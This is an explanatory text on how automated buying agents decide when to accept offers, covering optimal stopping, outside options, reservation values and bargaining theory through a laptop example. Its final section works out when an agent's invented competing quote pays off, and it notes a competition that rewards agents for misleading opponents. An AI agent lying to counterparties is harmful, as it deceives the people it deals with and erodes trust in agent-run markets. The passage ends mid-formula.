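    if it is worse than no deal:           refuse
    if it is as good as my next offer:     accept
    if t is earlier than t0:               refuse
    window = firm's offers during the last (deadline - t)
    if it is the best offer in window:     accept
    otherwise:                             refuse
```

This version still accepts $898. To avoid that, a designer could make the agent demand a minimum saving until its last turn.

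### How the rules performed

The ANAC 2010 ranking first suggested that acceptance rules mattered. The top three agents, Agent K, Yushu and Nozomi, based their acceptance decisions on both time and the offer's utility. IAMhaggler, FSEGA and IAMcrazyHaggler, which came fourth to sixth, used utility alone. Agent Smith used both and still finished last, which Baarslag and colleagues attribute to a programming mistake in its acceptance rule. But seven agents are a small sample, the same group had written Agent K and Nozomi, and the agents also differed in how they made offers.

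Baarslag and colleagues removed the acceptance rules from the ANAC agents to study accepting offers separately from making them. They gave Agent K, Yushu and IAMhaggler one new acceptance rule at a time and had them negotiate against all seven agents. The opponents could make offers but not accept them, so every deal depended on the rule being tested.

The agents met in four scenarios. In the smallest, with 27 possible outcomes, they negotiated the sale of a laptop, and both sides privately preferred a small screen. In the others, a bicycle maker bought parts from a supplier (180 outcomes), England and Zimbabwe discussed tobacco control (576), and two people with different tastes chose groceries together (1,600). Each session lasted up to three minutes, and a session without a deal scored zero. Deals did not lose value over time. The agents played both sides of every scenario, and with 15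 repetitions, each rule went through 2,520 sessions. The researchers tested 102 rules and settings in all, including these:

| Acceptance rule | Average utility | Sessions with a deal | Average utility of deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, best in window, from 98% of the time | 0.762 | 100% | 0.764 |
| Combined, average in window, from 99% | 0.759 | 98% | 0.774 |
| Combined, best offer ever, from 99% | 0.737 | 93% | 0.796 |
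| Next offer, s = 1.02, g = 0.04 | 0.737 | 89% | 0.830 |
| Previous offer, s = 1.02, g = 0.04 | 0.723 | 86% | 0.837 |
| Next offer, s = 1, g = 0 | 0.683 | 81% | 0.843 |
| Previous offer, s = 1, g = 0 | 0.680 | 80% | 0.851 |
| Anything after 95% of the time | 0.648 | 100% | 0.648 |
| Threshold of 0.55 | 0.619 | 92% | 0.671 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 0.343 | 36% | 0.952 |

The threshold of 0.9 produced the best deals in the table but the worst overall result, because nearly two-thirds of its sessions ended without a deal. The plain next-offer rule failed to reach a deal in about a fifth of its sessions. According to Baarslag and colleagues, many bidding strategies are designed mainly to model the opponent or match its concessions and take too little account of the time left, so the two sides may still not have agreed when time runs out. The combined condition produced deals in almost all of the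 sessions where the next-offer rule had failed, but the deals were somewhat worse.

Baarslag and colleagues report that their best combined condition scored at least 12% higher than the plain next-offer rule. Its advantage is only about 3% over the version of that rule with a scale factor of 1.02 and a gap of 0.04. A designer who already uses the plain rule can therefore get about two-thirds of the improvement by changing those two numbers.

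The agents' original acceptance rules averaged 0.737, also about 3% below the best combined condition. The paper also reports that they reached a deal in 89% of sessions, with an average deal of 0.774, but these figures do not multiply to 0.737, so at least one of the three is probably a misprint. Agent K had the most elaborate rule, which used the mean and variance of all offers received to estimate the best offer it was still likely to receive. It did better with the combined condition than with its own rule.

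No fixed threshold was best in every scenario. The best overall was 0.55, but the best was about 0.6 for the bicycle parts and between 0.7 and 0.8 for the groceries. In the laptop scenario, every threshold up to 0.8 did equally well, because most offers were good enough for the agent to accept immediately. A shopping agent that buys many kinds of goods would need a separate threshold for each kind, and would have to choose it before knowing what the seller was willing to offer.

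The opponents in these tests could not accept offers, which made the comparison cleaner but probably exaggerated the benefit of rules that secure a deal. A real firm's agent would accept the buyer's last offer in some of the talks that failed here, so an agent with a cautious rule would lose fewer deals than it did in these tests.

### From three-minute sessions to ten messages

The best combined condition switched on after 98% of the time had passed, with 3.6 seconds left in a three-minute session. Software can exchange enough offers in that time to give the agent a useful sample and several more chances to accept. In a ten-round purchase, the last 2% of the time contains only the final move. If a designer switches the condition on at round eight instead, the agent has to predict the firm's behaviour from two or three prices. The best value of t₀ is therefore a poor guide to when to switch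 on the condition in a negotiation with only a few rounds.

A round limit also removes part of the problem the condition was meant to solve. Baarslag and colleagues point out that an agent in a real-time session generally cannot tell which offer will be the last, but the laptop agent can count the rounds. On its final turn, it can accept any price below $900 without comparing it with earlier ones, provided the protocol gives it that turn and the firm has not already left.

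*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from much shorter talks. In a simulated freight market, nine kinds of agent bargained over transport prices, and each side had only six decisions in a negotiation. The simplest agent accepted an offer once it passed a threshold that fell with time. On its last turn, it took anything within its limit. Leaving out a small safety margin, the laptop version of the threshold would be

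highest acceptable price = 900 − 200 · (1 − t/10)²

with t counted in rounds. This gives $850 in round five, $868 in round six and $882 in round seven. The agent would turn down the firm's $870 in round six by a margin of $2 and buy at $855 in round seven. The paper describes its threshold as falling slowly at first and quickly near the end, but with an exponent of 2 the formula does the reverse, giving up three-quarters of the range by half-time.

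In the balanced market, with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, this agent had the worst results of the nine when it sold transport. It ended up with a customer 93% of the time but averaged $46 below the going rate. When it bought transport, it had the second-highest average profit, although the differences among the top eight buyers were too small to be statistically reliable. Its poor results as a seller may be partly due to that early fall in the threshold. The market also had a second stage, absent from a single laptop purchase, that chose among the agreed deals and favoured cheap sellers.

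Two of the other agents allow a cleaner comparison because they used the same model to make offers and differed only in how they accepted them. ML used a formula to weigh the current offer against the value of continuing, while ML2 had learned from examples when to accept. As sellers in the balanced market, ML averaged $46 above the going rate and won a customer 89% of the time, while ML2 averaged $99 above it and won a customer 79% of the time. Changing only the acceptance rule more than doubled the return, even though the agent made fewer sales. As buyers, the two did about equally well.

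De Avila-Armenta's group also found that the agent accepted far too early when ML's formula compared the firm's price to the agent's planned next offer, so the researchers switched to its previous offer. Baarslag and colleagues had seen no reason ever to prefer the previous offer. Two differences help reconcile these findings. First, ML's formula also reduced the value of continuing as time ran out, which already made the agent more likely to accept, and a generous planned offer added to this effect. Second, the number of moves matters. An agent that makes a great many offers changes each one only slightly, and in the three-minute sessions the two plain rules scored almost the same. With six or ten moves, one concession can be large. The Boulware laptop agent, for example, goes from $818 to $900 in its last step, so its next offer is a poor guide to what the laptop should cost.

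For the laptop, the plain next-offer rule works well with a steady schedule, and a small gap helps if the agent might miss its last turn. Accepting any saving on the last turn protects the buyer from losing a deal, but a firm that has met the same agent many times can wait for round ten and ask for $899. The agent can discourage this by refusing very small savings even in that round, because turning down $899 costs the buyer only a dollar but loses the firm a sale worth $139.

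## Calculating whether to wait for a better offer

The acceptance rules above compare the firm's latest price with the agent's own plans or with the firm's earlier prices. But a buyer who accepts an offer gives up whatever she would get by continuing to bargain. If her agent can estimate the expected value of continuing, it should accept any offer worth at least that much. Mathematicians call this kind of decision an optimal stopping problem. In the classic version, an owner must sell an asset by a deadline, offers arrive one at a time, and a refused offer cannot be accepted later.

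### Working backwards from the last offer

Suppose each offer from the firm has a utility to the buyer that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the firm offered before. Let r be her reservation value and v(j) the expected result of refusing the current offer with j offers still to come. If no more offers are coming, refusing leaves her with r. Otherwise the agent will receive another offer, X, and take the better of X and the value of refusing it:

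- v(0) = r
- v(j) = E[max(X, v(j − 1))]

E stands for the average over all possible values of X. Write s for v(j − 1). With probability s, the next offer is worth less than s, so the agent refuses it and gets s on average. With probability 1 − s, the offer is worth more, and such offers average (1 + s)/2. Therefore

v(j) = s · s + (1 − s) · (1 + s)/2 = (1 + s²)/2

The agent should accept an offer worth v(j) or more. The prices in the table use the buyer's usual scale, on which a reservation value of 0.4 means another shop sells an equivalent laptop for $820.

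| Offers still to come | Threshold, r = 0 | Highest acceptable price | Threshold, r = 0.4 | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $800 | 0.58 | $784 |
| 2 | 0.625 | $775 | 0.668 | $766 |
| 3 | 0.695 | $761 | 0.723 | $755 |
| 10 | 0.861 | $728 | 0.867 | $727 |

The agent becomes less demanding as the offers run out. The prices for r = 0 match those in the calculated concession plan, because that plan used the same recursion.

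A better alternative makes the agent choosier because the agent can take it if the last offer is bad. With one offer to come and r = 0, the agent can expect 0.5. With r = 0.4, there is a 40% chance that the last offer is worth less than the alternative. In that case, taking the alternative improves the result by 0.2 on average, which adds 0.08 to the threshold. With ten offers to come, the agent will rarely need the alternative, so an alternative that is $80 cheaper changes the threshold by only about a dollar.

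### Random offers and improving ones

Baarslag and Hindriks (2013) argue in *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* that a firm's offers can look random to the buyer, even though the firm does not choose them at random. The firm's agent may consider several packages equally good without knowing which the buyer prefers, so the value to her of successive offers rises and falls. In ANAC 2011, only 25% of moves gave the other side a better offer than the one before.

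An agent can also handle offers that are not uniformly distributed, by listing every possible package and calculating how often each level of utility occurs. In the tobacco-control scenario between England and Zimbabwe, most packages are of middling value. The threshold is 0.573 with one offer to come and 0.934 with 100, compared with 0.5 and 0.981 for uniform offers. The agent can hold out for more near the end because very bad packages are rare, but it should settle for less at the start because very good ones are rare too.

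Baarslag and Hindriks compared this method with all the agents from ANAC 2010 and 2011 and with several standard concession schedules. The opponent made random offers for 10 or 100 rounds and could not accept the agent's offers, so the optimal stopping agent demanded its best outcome every time. When the two sides divided a pie, it averaged 86% of the pie in 10 rounds and 98% in 100. In the tobacco scenario, it scored about 0.79 in 10 rounds and 0.93 in 100. It beat every other agent, as expected, since no rule can do better when the forecast is exactly right.

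The best fixed threshold earns slightly less than optimal stopping. With two random offers, the threshold earns 0.593 on average and optimal stopping earns 0.625. With 100 offers, the figures are 0.969 and 0.981. Part of the loss comes from refusing the last offer when it falls below the threshold. With ten offers, the best fixed threshold earns about 0.83, or 0.85 if the agent accepts any offer on its last turn, and optimal stopping earns 0.86. For the laptop, the full calculation is therefore worth only about $2.50 more than a well-chosen threshold with a last-turn exception.

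The method can also handle a firm whose offers improve. If the next offer is equally likely to be worth anything from a to b, and s lies between them, then

v(j) = s + (b − s)² / (2(b − a))

If s is above b, the next offer cannot be better than s, so v(j) is s. If s is below a, the agent will accept the next offer whatever it is, so v(j) is the average of a and b.

Suppose the agent expects three more prices: one between $820 and $900, one between $800 and $880, and a last one between $780 and $860. The last price averages $820, so when only that price is left, the agent's limit is $820 and it should refuse anything higher. With two prices left, the next one has a one-in-four chance of beating $820, by $10 on average, so the limit falls to $817.50. With three left, the next price cannot beat $817.50, so the limit stays there. An agent that has just received an offer of $825 should therefore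 wait, even though the firm's next price will almost certainly be higher.

In practice, the agent has to forecast these ranges. Baarslag and Hindriks used Gaussian process regression, the method described earlier for predicting a firm's concessions, in six scenarios with between 3 and 188,160 possible outcomes. The opponents followed fixed schedules, from never conceding to conceding early. One version of the agent used the forecast and its margin of error without adjustment. It overestimated future offers and held out too long, because the researchers had based the forecast on the best offer in each period. A more cautious version, which assumed that the next offer could be worth as little as zero or as much as two standard deviations above the forecast, scored highest among the agents without inside information. A plain Boulware agent also did surprisingly well without a forecast, because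 its opponents conceded with time whatever it did. The differences were small, partly because the opponents never conceded fully.

### Asking other sellers

A consumer can also look for a better price elsewhere. Each quotation takes her some time, but she can usually go back to an earlier one. If the shops are all alike, she should get another quotation as long as its expected saving is worth more to her than the time it takes.

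Suppose other shops' prices for the laptop are equally likely to be anywhere from $800 to $1,000, and each quotation costs the buyer $9 in time and trouble. If her best price so far is p, the next shop beats it with probability (p − 800)/200, by (p − 800)/2 on average. The expected saving equals the cost when

(p − 800)² / 400 = 9

which gives a cut-off of $860. With $900 in hand, another quotation saves $25 on average, so it is worth getting. With $840 in hand, it saves only $4. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on stopping rules, derives the equivalent rule for a seller. It also shows that, with no limit on the number of offers, the rule is the same whether or not earlier offers stay open. The cut-off never changes, so the seller never wants to go back to an offer it has refused.

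The cut-off also matters for the talks with the firm. If there are plenty of shops left to ask, a buyer who walks away will need 3.3 quotations on average, costing $30, and will then pay an average of $830, for a total of $860. Her agent should therefore refuse $870 from the firm, even though that beats the $900 offer she already has. With only one shop left to ask, walking away costs $884 on average, so the limit rises to $884. Software can make quotations much cheaper. At 25 cents each, with plenty of shops left, the cut-off falls to $810.

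When shops differ, the agent must also decide which to ask first. Weitzman (1979) proved in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* that it should calculate a separate cut-off for each shop and start with the lowest. It should stop once its best price beats the cut-off of every shop it has not asked. For example, one shop's price might be anywhere from $840 to $880, while a clearance outlet has a 25% chance of selling the laptop for $760 and otherwise charges over $900. At $9 a quotation, the cut-offs are about $867 and $796. The ordinary shop would save the buyer more on average if she could ask only one, but the agent should try the outlet first because a price of $760 there would end the search.

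Weitzman's proof assumes that the buyer knows the range of prices, asks one shop at a time and has no deadline. A real buyer may have to learn the range as she searches. If the first three shops all charge more than $950, her agent should doubt that prices start at $800. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) gives a condition under which a buyer who is still learning can keep comparing the cost of one more quotation with its expected saving. Her cut-off then changes with her beliefs. She can also learn from other people's searches, as the customers do in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), which builds on Weitzman's rule.

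An agent can search for other offers while it bargains. Li, Giampapa and Sycara (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation Decisions with Uncertain Dynamic Outside Options*, found that negotiators did significantly better when they considered their other options, and better still, on average, when they also anticipated options that might appear later.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

In optimal stopping, the buyer can forecast the firm's offers but not influence them. Baarslag and Hindriks acknowledge that demanding the best outcome every round, as their test agent did, would not work in a real negotiation. Suppose a firm asking $870 matches the buyer's concessions. If the buyer's agent repeats its offer of $810, the price stays at $870 and waiting gains nothing. If the agent raises its offer to $830, the firm drops to $850. The agent therefore needs a separate forecast for each counter-offer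 it might make.

Refusing an offer also gives the firm a chance to accept the agent's counter-offer. If the chance of that is q, then

value of refusing = q · u(counter-offer) + (1 − q) · v

where v is the expected result if the firm turns the counter-offer down. Suppose the agent plans to offer $830, with a 40% chance of success, and otherwise expects to pay $860. Refusing then leads to an average price of $848. The agent should turn down $855, although it would have accepted that price if it had ignored its own counter-offer.

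The buyer's search can change the firm's offers too. *Dynamic Outside Options and Optimal Negotiation Strategies* analyses a negotiator facing someone whose alternatives change over time. When the other person is tempted to leave, the negotiator's best strategy is to promise a gradually larger share and allow more time to explore the alternative. A forecast of the firm's offers based on buyers without alternatives could therefore be too pessimistic for a buyer with a good one.

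Another risk is that the next offer never comes. Katriel (2025), in *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers*, solves the problem for offers that arrive at random times. If the agent expects m more offers on average, and their utilities are uniform from 0 to 1, the threshold is

1 − 2 / (m + 2/(1 − r))

If three offers are expected but none is guaranteed, and r = 0, the threshold is 0.6 rather than 0.695, so the laptop agent should accept $780 instead of holding out for $761.

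The agent should be even more cautious if the firm might end the talks. If there is a one-in-five chance of this before each new offer, the highest acceptable prices with one, two and three offers to come are $820, $807 and $803. Extra rounds add very little because the firm may not stay for them. If the firm would honour its $850 offer until the deadline and the consumer loses nothing by waiting, the agent has no reason to accept early. *Optimal Stopping Problem with Uncertain Recall* (Ikuta, 1988) covers the cases in between, where an earlier offer has a known probability of disappearing.

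Agents that learn when to accept an offer can be too cautious about the deadline. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares missing the deadline to walking off a cliff, since both sides then get nothing. When delay carried no penalty and opponents conceded over time, the best policy was to wait until the last moment, but the trained agents tended to accept sooner.

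A wrong forecast can make the calculation worse than a simple rule. Suppose the laptop agent will receive four offers and believes that prices range evenly from $700 to $900, but they actually range from $760 to $900 because the firm will not sell below cost. The agent's thresholds are then too strict, and it saves the buyer about $90 on average, compared with $104 if it knew the correct range. An agent that accepted any price up to $830, and anything below $900 on its last turn, would save her $101 without any forecast. Any cut-off from $800 to $850 would also beat the mistaken calculation.

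Learned policies can fail in the same way when conditions change. In the freight market of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, one policy had trained only in isolated negotiations. As a seller of transport, it found a customer 62% of the time, but this fell to 16% when customers were scarce and it had to compete for them. Another policy received input values in the tournament that differed from those it had trained on. As a buyer, it earned less than each of its eight rivals in two of the three market conditions, although it nearly always found a seller.

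### Checking a forecast against past sessions

A consumer buying one laptop has no past sessions to learn from, but the company that runs her agent may have thousands. It can build the forecast from some of them and test it on others. The most basic check is whether the seller's actual prices are higher or lower than predicted on average, because a consistent error in one direction makes the agent wait too long or settle too soon.

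The company should also check the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent forecast a 70% chance of a price below $840 in each of 100 sessions, but such a price came in only 50 of them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Here it is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7², or 0.29. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

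Better forecasts do not always lead to better deals. Baarslag points out that the top three agents in both ANAC 2010 and ANAC 2011 did not model their opponents' preferences, yet outperformed agents that did. The company should therefore replay old sessions, once with the calculated thresholds and once with a simple acceptance rule, and compare the average savings. If the calculated thresholds do not save more, the agent should use the simple rule.

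Replays have two weaknesses. The firm's old prices were partly responses to the old agent's offers, so they may not show how the firm would treat a tougher agent. The records are also incomplete if the old agent bought as soon as the price fell below $850, because its records of rounds nine and ten then come mostly from stubborn firms, and a forecast based on them will make waiting look worse than it is. The company can correct for this by having the agent keep bargaining past its usual stopping point in a few randomly chosen sessions, though it should compensate any buyer who loses a deal as a result.

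An agent can also get poor results by using a good forecast badly. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates bad forecasts from bad decisions by using simulated opponents whose limits and behaviour are known exactly. It runs the same negotiation with the agent's own estimates, then with the correct probabilities, and then with the opponent's actual limit, urgency and bargaining stance. If the correct probabilities improve the result, the agent's forecast was at fault. If the agent still falls well short of the best possible policy when it knows the opponent's actual details, the designer needs to fix how it makes decisions, because more data about firms will not help.

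## Using and protecting the reservation value

A buyer's agent needs the reservation value to decide which offers to refuse and which to send, even when the offers it sends are far from that limit. The agent also has to hide the value, because a firm that knew the buyer would pay up to $900 could ask for $899 and wait.

The reservation value is easy to program as a floor. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues do this in MiCRO, a strategy that concedes only in reply to new offers. Their agent refuses any offer below the floor and repeats an earlier proposal when the next deal on its list would fall below it.

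Some agents keep a margin above the floor. The simplest agent in the freight market of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues judges offers by a stricter working limit:

working limit = true limit + f · (target − true limit)

With a target of $700 and f at 0.1, the laptop agent's working limit is $880. The agent drops the margin on its last turn, so it then accepts a tiny saving that it would have refused while there was still time to get a bigger one.

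### How a backup changes the offers

A buyer with a good alternative loses less when the firm refuses, so her agent can take more risks. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, worked out the best sequence of offers for an agent in this position. They extend the 2015 method from Baarslag's group, which planned a sequence from the estimated chance, p, that the other side would accept each offer, but gave the agent nothing to fall back on. Florijn and colleagues drop the cost of making offers and add the reservation value, rv, which the agent gets if all k offers fail. The extra term in the expected payoff is

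(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ) · rv

In the paper's example, Bo has time to suggest one restaurant to a friend, Ace. If Ace says no, Bo either gets nothing or eats a meal from the freezer worth 0.2.

| Suggestion | Utility to Bo | Chance that Ace accepts | Expected utility, no backup | Expected utility, freezer meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
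| Fast food | 0.3 | 90% | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Without the freezer meal, Bo should suggest fast food. With it, Bo should suggest sushi, which Ace will probably turn down.

The same thing happens with the laptop. The next table uses the four prices and acceptance chances from the section on concessions and measures each saving against the other shop's price.

| Offer | Chance that the firm accepts | Expected saving, other shop at $900 | Expected saving, other shop at $840 |
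|---|---|---|---|
| $740 | 20% | $32 | $20 |
| $780 | 40% | $48 | $24 |
| $820 | 70% | $56 | $14 |
| $860 | 90% | $36 | worse than no deal |

If the agent has one offer left, it should offer $820 when the other shop charges $900 and $780 when it charges $840.

For longer sequences, Florijn and colleagues treat the backup as an extra offer that comes last and always succeeds, then add real offers one at a time as in the 2015 method. They prove that this still finds the best sequence. With 200 possible prices and ten rounds, checking every sequence would take about 10²³ calculations, while this method needs roughly 400,000.

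With two offers left, the laptop agent should send $780 and then $820 if the other shop charges $900, or $740 and then $780 if it charges $840. With three left, it should send $740, $780 and $820 in both cases. As in optimal stopping, the backup matters most when few offers are left. The proof also assumes the acceptance probabilities stay fixed. If a low offer might make the firm leave, the agent should bid less boldly than in this plan.

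### Reading the limit from a few offers

Suppose the buyer's agent follows a mild Boulware schedule that starts at $700 and reaches $900 in round ten, with an exponent of 2. It offers $708 in round two and $732 in round four. The firm's agent guesses that the offers follow the usual formula:

offer(t) = 700 + R · (t/10)^e

The offers have been $8 and then $32 above the starting price. Doubling the time quadrupled the rise, so 2^e = 4 and e is 2. The range R is then 32/0.4², or $200, which puts the end point at $900. The buyer's offer of $772 in round six fits the curve exactly. The firm can now hold its price for the remaining four rounds.

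Early estimates are fragile. If the agent had offered $709 in round two instead of $708, the same calculation would have given a limit of about $871. Later offers soon correct such errors.

The firm also needs to know the deadline. If it thought the buyer's agent had twelve rounds, it would infer a limit of $988 from the offers in rounds two and four. It can also infer only where the agent's schedule of offers ends. If the schedule stops at $860, the offers won't reveal that the buyer would pay up to $900, and the agent can still accept a price between $860 and $900 on its last turn.

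### A competition about finding the limit

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) made the opponent's reservation value the main unknown in its 2024 league. Under the rules in *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023), each agent knew its own utility function and its opponent's, but not the opponent's reservation value. In some sessions the two agents divided a fixed total, and in others the total depended on the deal. An agent received the utility of its deal, or its reservation value if the talks failed, and could not save information between sessions. The rules gave deadlines of 10 to 1,000 rounds, but *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 10,000.

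An agent that knows the other side's limit can hold out until its last turn and then offer barely more than that limit. The laptop agent would offer $761. Most of the 21 teams built agents that used this kind of strategy, conceding nothing until the last moment. Deals did not lose value over time, so the agents lost nothing by waiting. The main remaining task was to estimate the limit, and the teams tried several methods. The table combines descriptions of these methods from Aydoğan and colleagues' paper with scores published by ANAC (2024) for six of the ten finalists.

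| Agent | Method, where described | Individual score | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shochan | Adapts to the opponent and the type of scenario | 0.4051 | 0.8847 |
| UOAgent | | 0.4038 | 0.8668 |
| AgentRenting2024 | Neural network | 0.3939 | 0.8654 |
| NayesianNice | Bayesian learning | 0.3328 | 0.8782 |
| CARCAgent | Curve fitting and linear regression | 0.3130 | 0.8809 |
| AgentNyan | | 0.2541 | 0.8279 |

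The Nash score measures how close an agent's deals came to the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no deal, a common standard for a balanced agreement. CARCAgent had the second-best Nash score but ranked eighth of ten for its own results, so an agent can find balanced deals without doing especially well for its owner. The scores don't measure how accurate each agent's estimates were, so we can't tell from them which method of inference is best.

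Shochan won both prizes. In scenarios where its concessions were especially valuable to the opponent, it conceded gradually instead of waiting until the end of the negotiation. For a laptop buyer, that would mean conceding early on a warranty she barely wants while holding firm on price.

### Why both sides shade their bids

When a buyer and seller both hide their limits, they can miss a good deal. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses this with a game in which each side submits a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint between the two prices, and otherwise there is no deal.

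Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each side knows only its own number. In equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone,

- the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12
- the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4

Economists call this shading. The seller's possible asking prices are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer raises her bid b slightly, she wins a few extra trades, each worth v − b to her. But she also pays half of the increase in every trade she would have made anyway, and the number of those is proportional to b − 1/4. The best bid balances the two effects:

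v − b = (b − 1/4)/2

Solving for b gives the buyer's formula. With v = 0.6 and c = 0.4, the buyer bids 0.483 and the seller asks 0.517, so they don't trade, although a deal would have gained them 0.2 in total. If both had bid honestly, they would have traded at 0.5. But a buyer who bids honestly while sellers shade does worse on average. With v = 0.6, her expected gain falls from 0.061 to 0.046.

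For the laptop, suppose each side's limit could be anywhere from $700 to $1,000. The buyer, with a limit of $900, bids $858. The firm, with a cost of $760, asks for $815, and they trade at about $837. If the laptop had cost the firm $840, it would have asked for $868, and the two sides would have missed a deal worth $60. They trade only if their limits are at least $75 apart. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost.

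Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that better bargaining rules cannot eliminate such losses. They assumed that the buyer's and seller's values are private and independent, that the ranges of possible values overlap and have no gaps, and that both sides care only about their average gain. Under these conditions, no set of rules can ensure that the two sides trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless somebody subsidises the trade or forces people to take part.

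The proof covers every possible bargaining procedure by imagining a mediator who asks both sides for their values and then makes the moves that each would have made in the original game. Neither side has a reason to lie to this mediator, so it is enough to study procedures in which both report honestly. In the example with values from 0 to 1, honest reporting and fully efficient trade require giving each side the entire gain from the deal. The mediator must therefore pay out twice what the trade creates, which requires a subsidy. The smallest sufficient subsidy is 1/6, or $50 on the laptop's $300 range, which equals the average gain from efficient trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that, in this example, the equilibrium with shaded bids achieves the largest average gain possible without a subsidy.

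The theorem has limits. If every buyer values the item more than any seller does, a fixed price between the two ranges always works. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. For example, if the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. When a fixed price does lose trades, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that it need not lose more than half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that fully efficient trade is possible if the two sides are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough.

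Lecture notes from Ohio State University point out another assumption, that neither side can prove what the item is worth to it. This assumption matters more to a shopper, because a buyer's agent that can show the firm a genuine $840 quotation has at least some proof.

### Private deadlines

The sealed-price game ends after one move. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* found that in longer talks the two sides reveal their values gradually, at a rate that depends on how much they lose from delay. A side that loses little by waiting therefore has an advantage, and the other side may not know it.

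In *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings studied agents whose deadlines and limits are both private. Each agent knows two possible values for the other's deadline and two for the other's limit, with a probability for each. Each agent concedes over time and offers its limit by its deadline if they haven't agreed before then. When both choose their best strategy and have good enough estimates, the agent with the longer deadline gets the whole gain from the trade.

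If the buyer's agent has ten rounds and the firm's has twelve, the firm can hold its price until the buyer's agent offers $900 for the laptop. If the deadlines are reversed, the buyer can get it for $760, which is $140 less. The agents agree at the earlier deadline if at least one of them benefits from waiting, and near the start if delay hurts both.

A wrong estimate of the seller's limit can prevent a deal. A buyer's agent that insists on the lower of two possible limits gets nothing if the higher one is correct. In one of Fatima and colleagues' simulations, insisting on the lower limit was worthwhile only if the probability that it was correct was above about 65%. This threshold fell as the difference between the two limits grew.

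The extreme split also depends on agents that give up everything at their deadlines. If the buyer's agent makes a final offer of $850 in round ten and then leaves, the firm's two extra rounds are useless, and it must take a $90 profit or lose the sale. Even so, the agent should protect the buyer's deadline as carefully as her price limit. Asking whether the laptop can arrive by Friday tells the firm roughly when she has to decide, so the agent can ask for the firm's full list of delivery dates instead.

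### New quotations and credible exits

The limit can change while the agents are bargaining. Suppose the buyer's agent has been raising its offer by $20 a round and has just offered $820 in round six. Another shop then quotes $840 for an equivalent laptop, with all costs included. The agent should lower its limit to $840 before it judges the firm's next price, which raises the reservation value on the buyer's scale from 0 to 0.3. It should also recalculate its remaining offers. Another $20 step would reach the new limit in round seven, while $5 steps would reach it in round ten.

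A quotation that expires after round eight supports the lower limit only until then. An unfinished negotiation with another seller is even less certain. If it has an even chance of ending at $820 and the buyer would otherwise pay $900, a buyer who leaves this firm will pay $860 on average. Florijn and colleagues suggest treating parallel talks as a backup that is available only with some probability, though they leave the optimal plan to future work. A freight agent built by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues already used a rule of this kind, conceding up to 50% faster when its other talks looked unpromising.

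Whether the agent should mention the $840 quotation depends on what the firm is asking. If the firm won't go below $870, the quotation gives it a reason to. If it is already asking $830, mentioning the quotation would only suggest to the firm that it could have charged more.

A threat to leave works if the firm believes the buyer would be better off leaving. With the $840 quotation, she would save $30 by walking away from an offer of $870, and her agent can send the firm a link to the other shop's page as proof. A threat to walk away from $835 is much weaker, since carrying it out would cost her $5.

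As Florijn and colleagues point out, an agent that can make offers at no cost has no reason to leave early. Another offer might succeed, and the backup will still be there if it doesn't. The agent should leave when the backup is about to disappear or when another round would cost more than its expected saving. For example, if another round costs the buyer $2 in delay and has a 10% chance of saving her $15, the expected saving is only $1.50, so the agent should leave.

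The company that runs the agent can make the agent's threats to leave more credible by setting the rule for walking away in advance and applying it for every customer. A seller that has seen thousands of these agents leave for good will take the next warning seriously. If the agents usually come back an hour later and accept the old price, the seller will let them leave without improving its offer.

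### Bluffing about alternatives

The agent could also invent a competing quote. Suppose the firm holds at $860, the buyer's real alternative costs $900, and her agent claims that another shop charges $820. If the firm believes this and drops to $819, she saves $41. If the firm tells the agent to take the other offer and ends the talks, she has to pay $900, which is $40 more than the firm's offer. The bluff is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 49% chance of working, and a firm that tracks its competitors' prices can often check the claim.

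Researchers have begun to treat deception as a skill to measure. The rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) reward agents for misleading their opponents. ANAC gives the example of Anna and Bart, who are dividing apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes bananas least but pretends to like them most. She then offers Bart the bananas as if this were a sacrifice, and keeps the other fruit. An agent's score in the league is

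(u − r)/(m − r) + τ/(τ + τ′)

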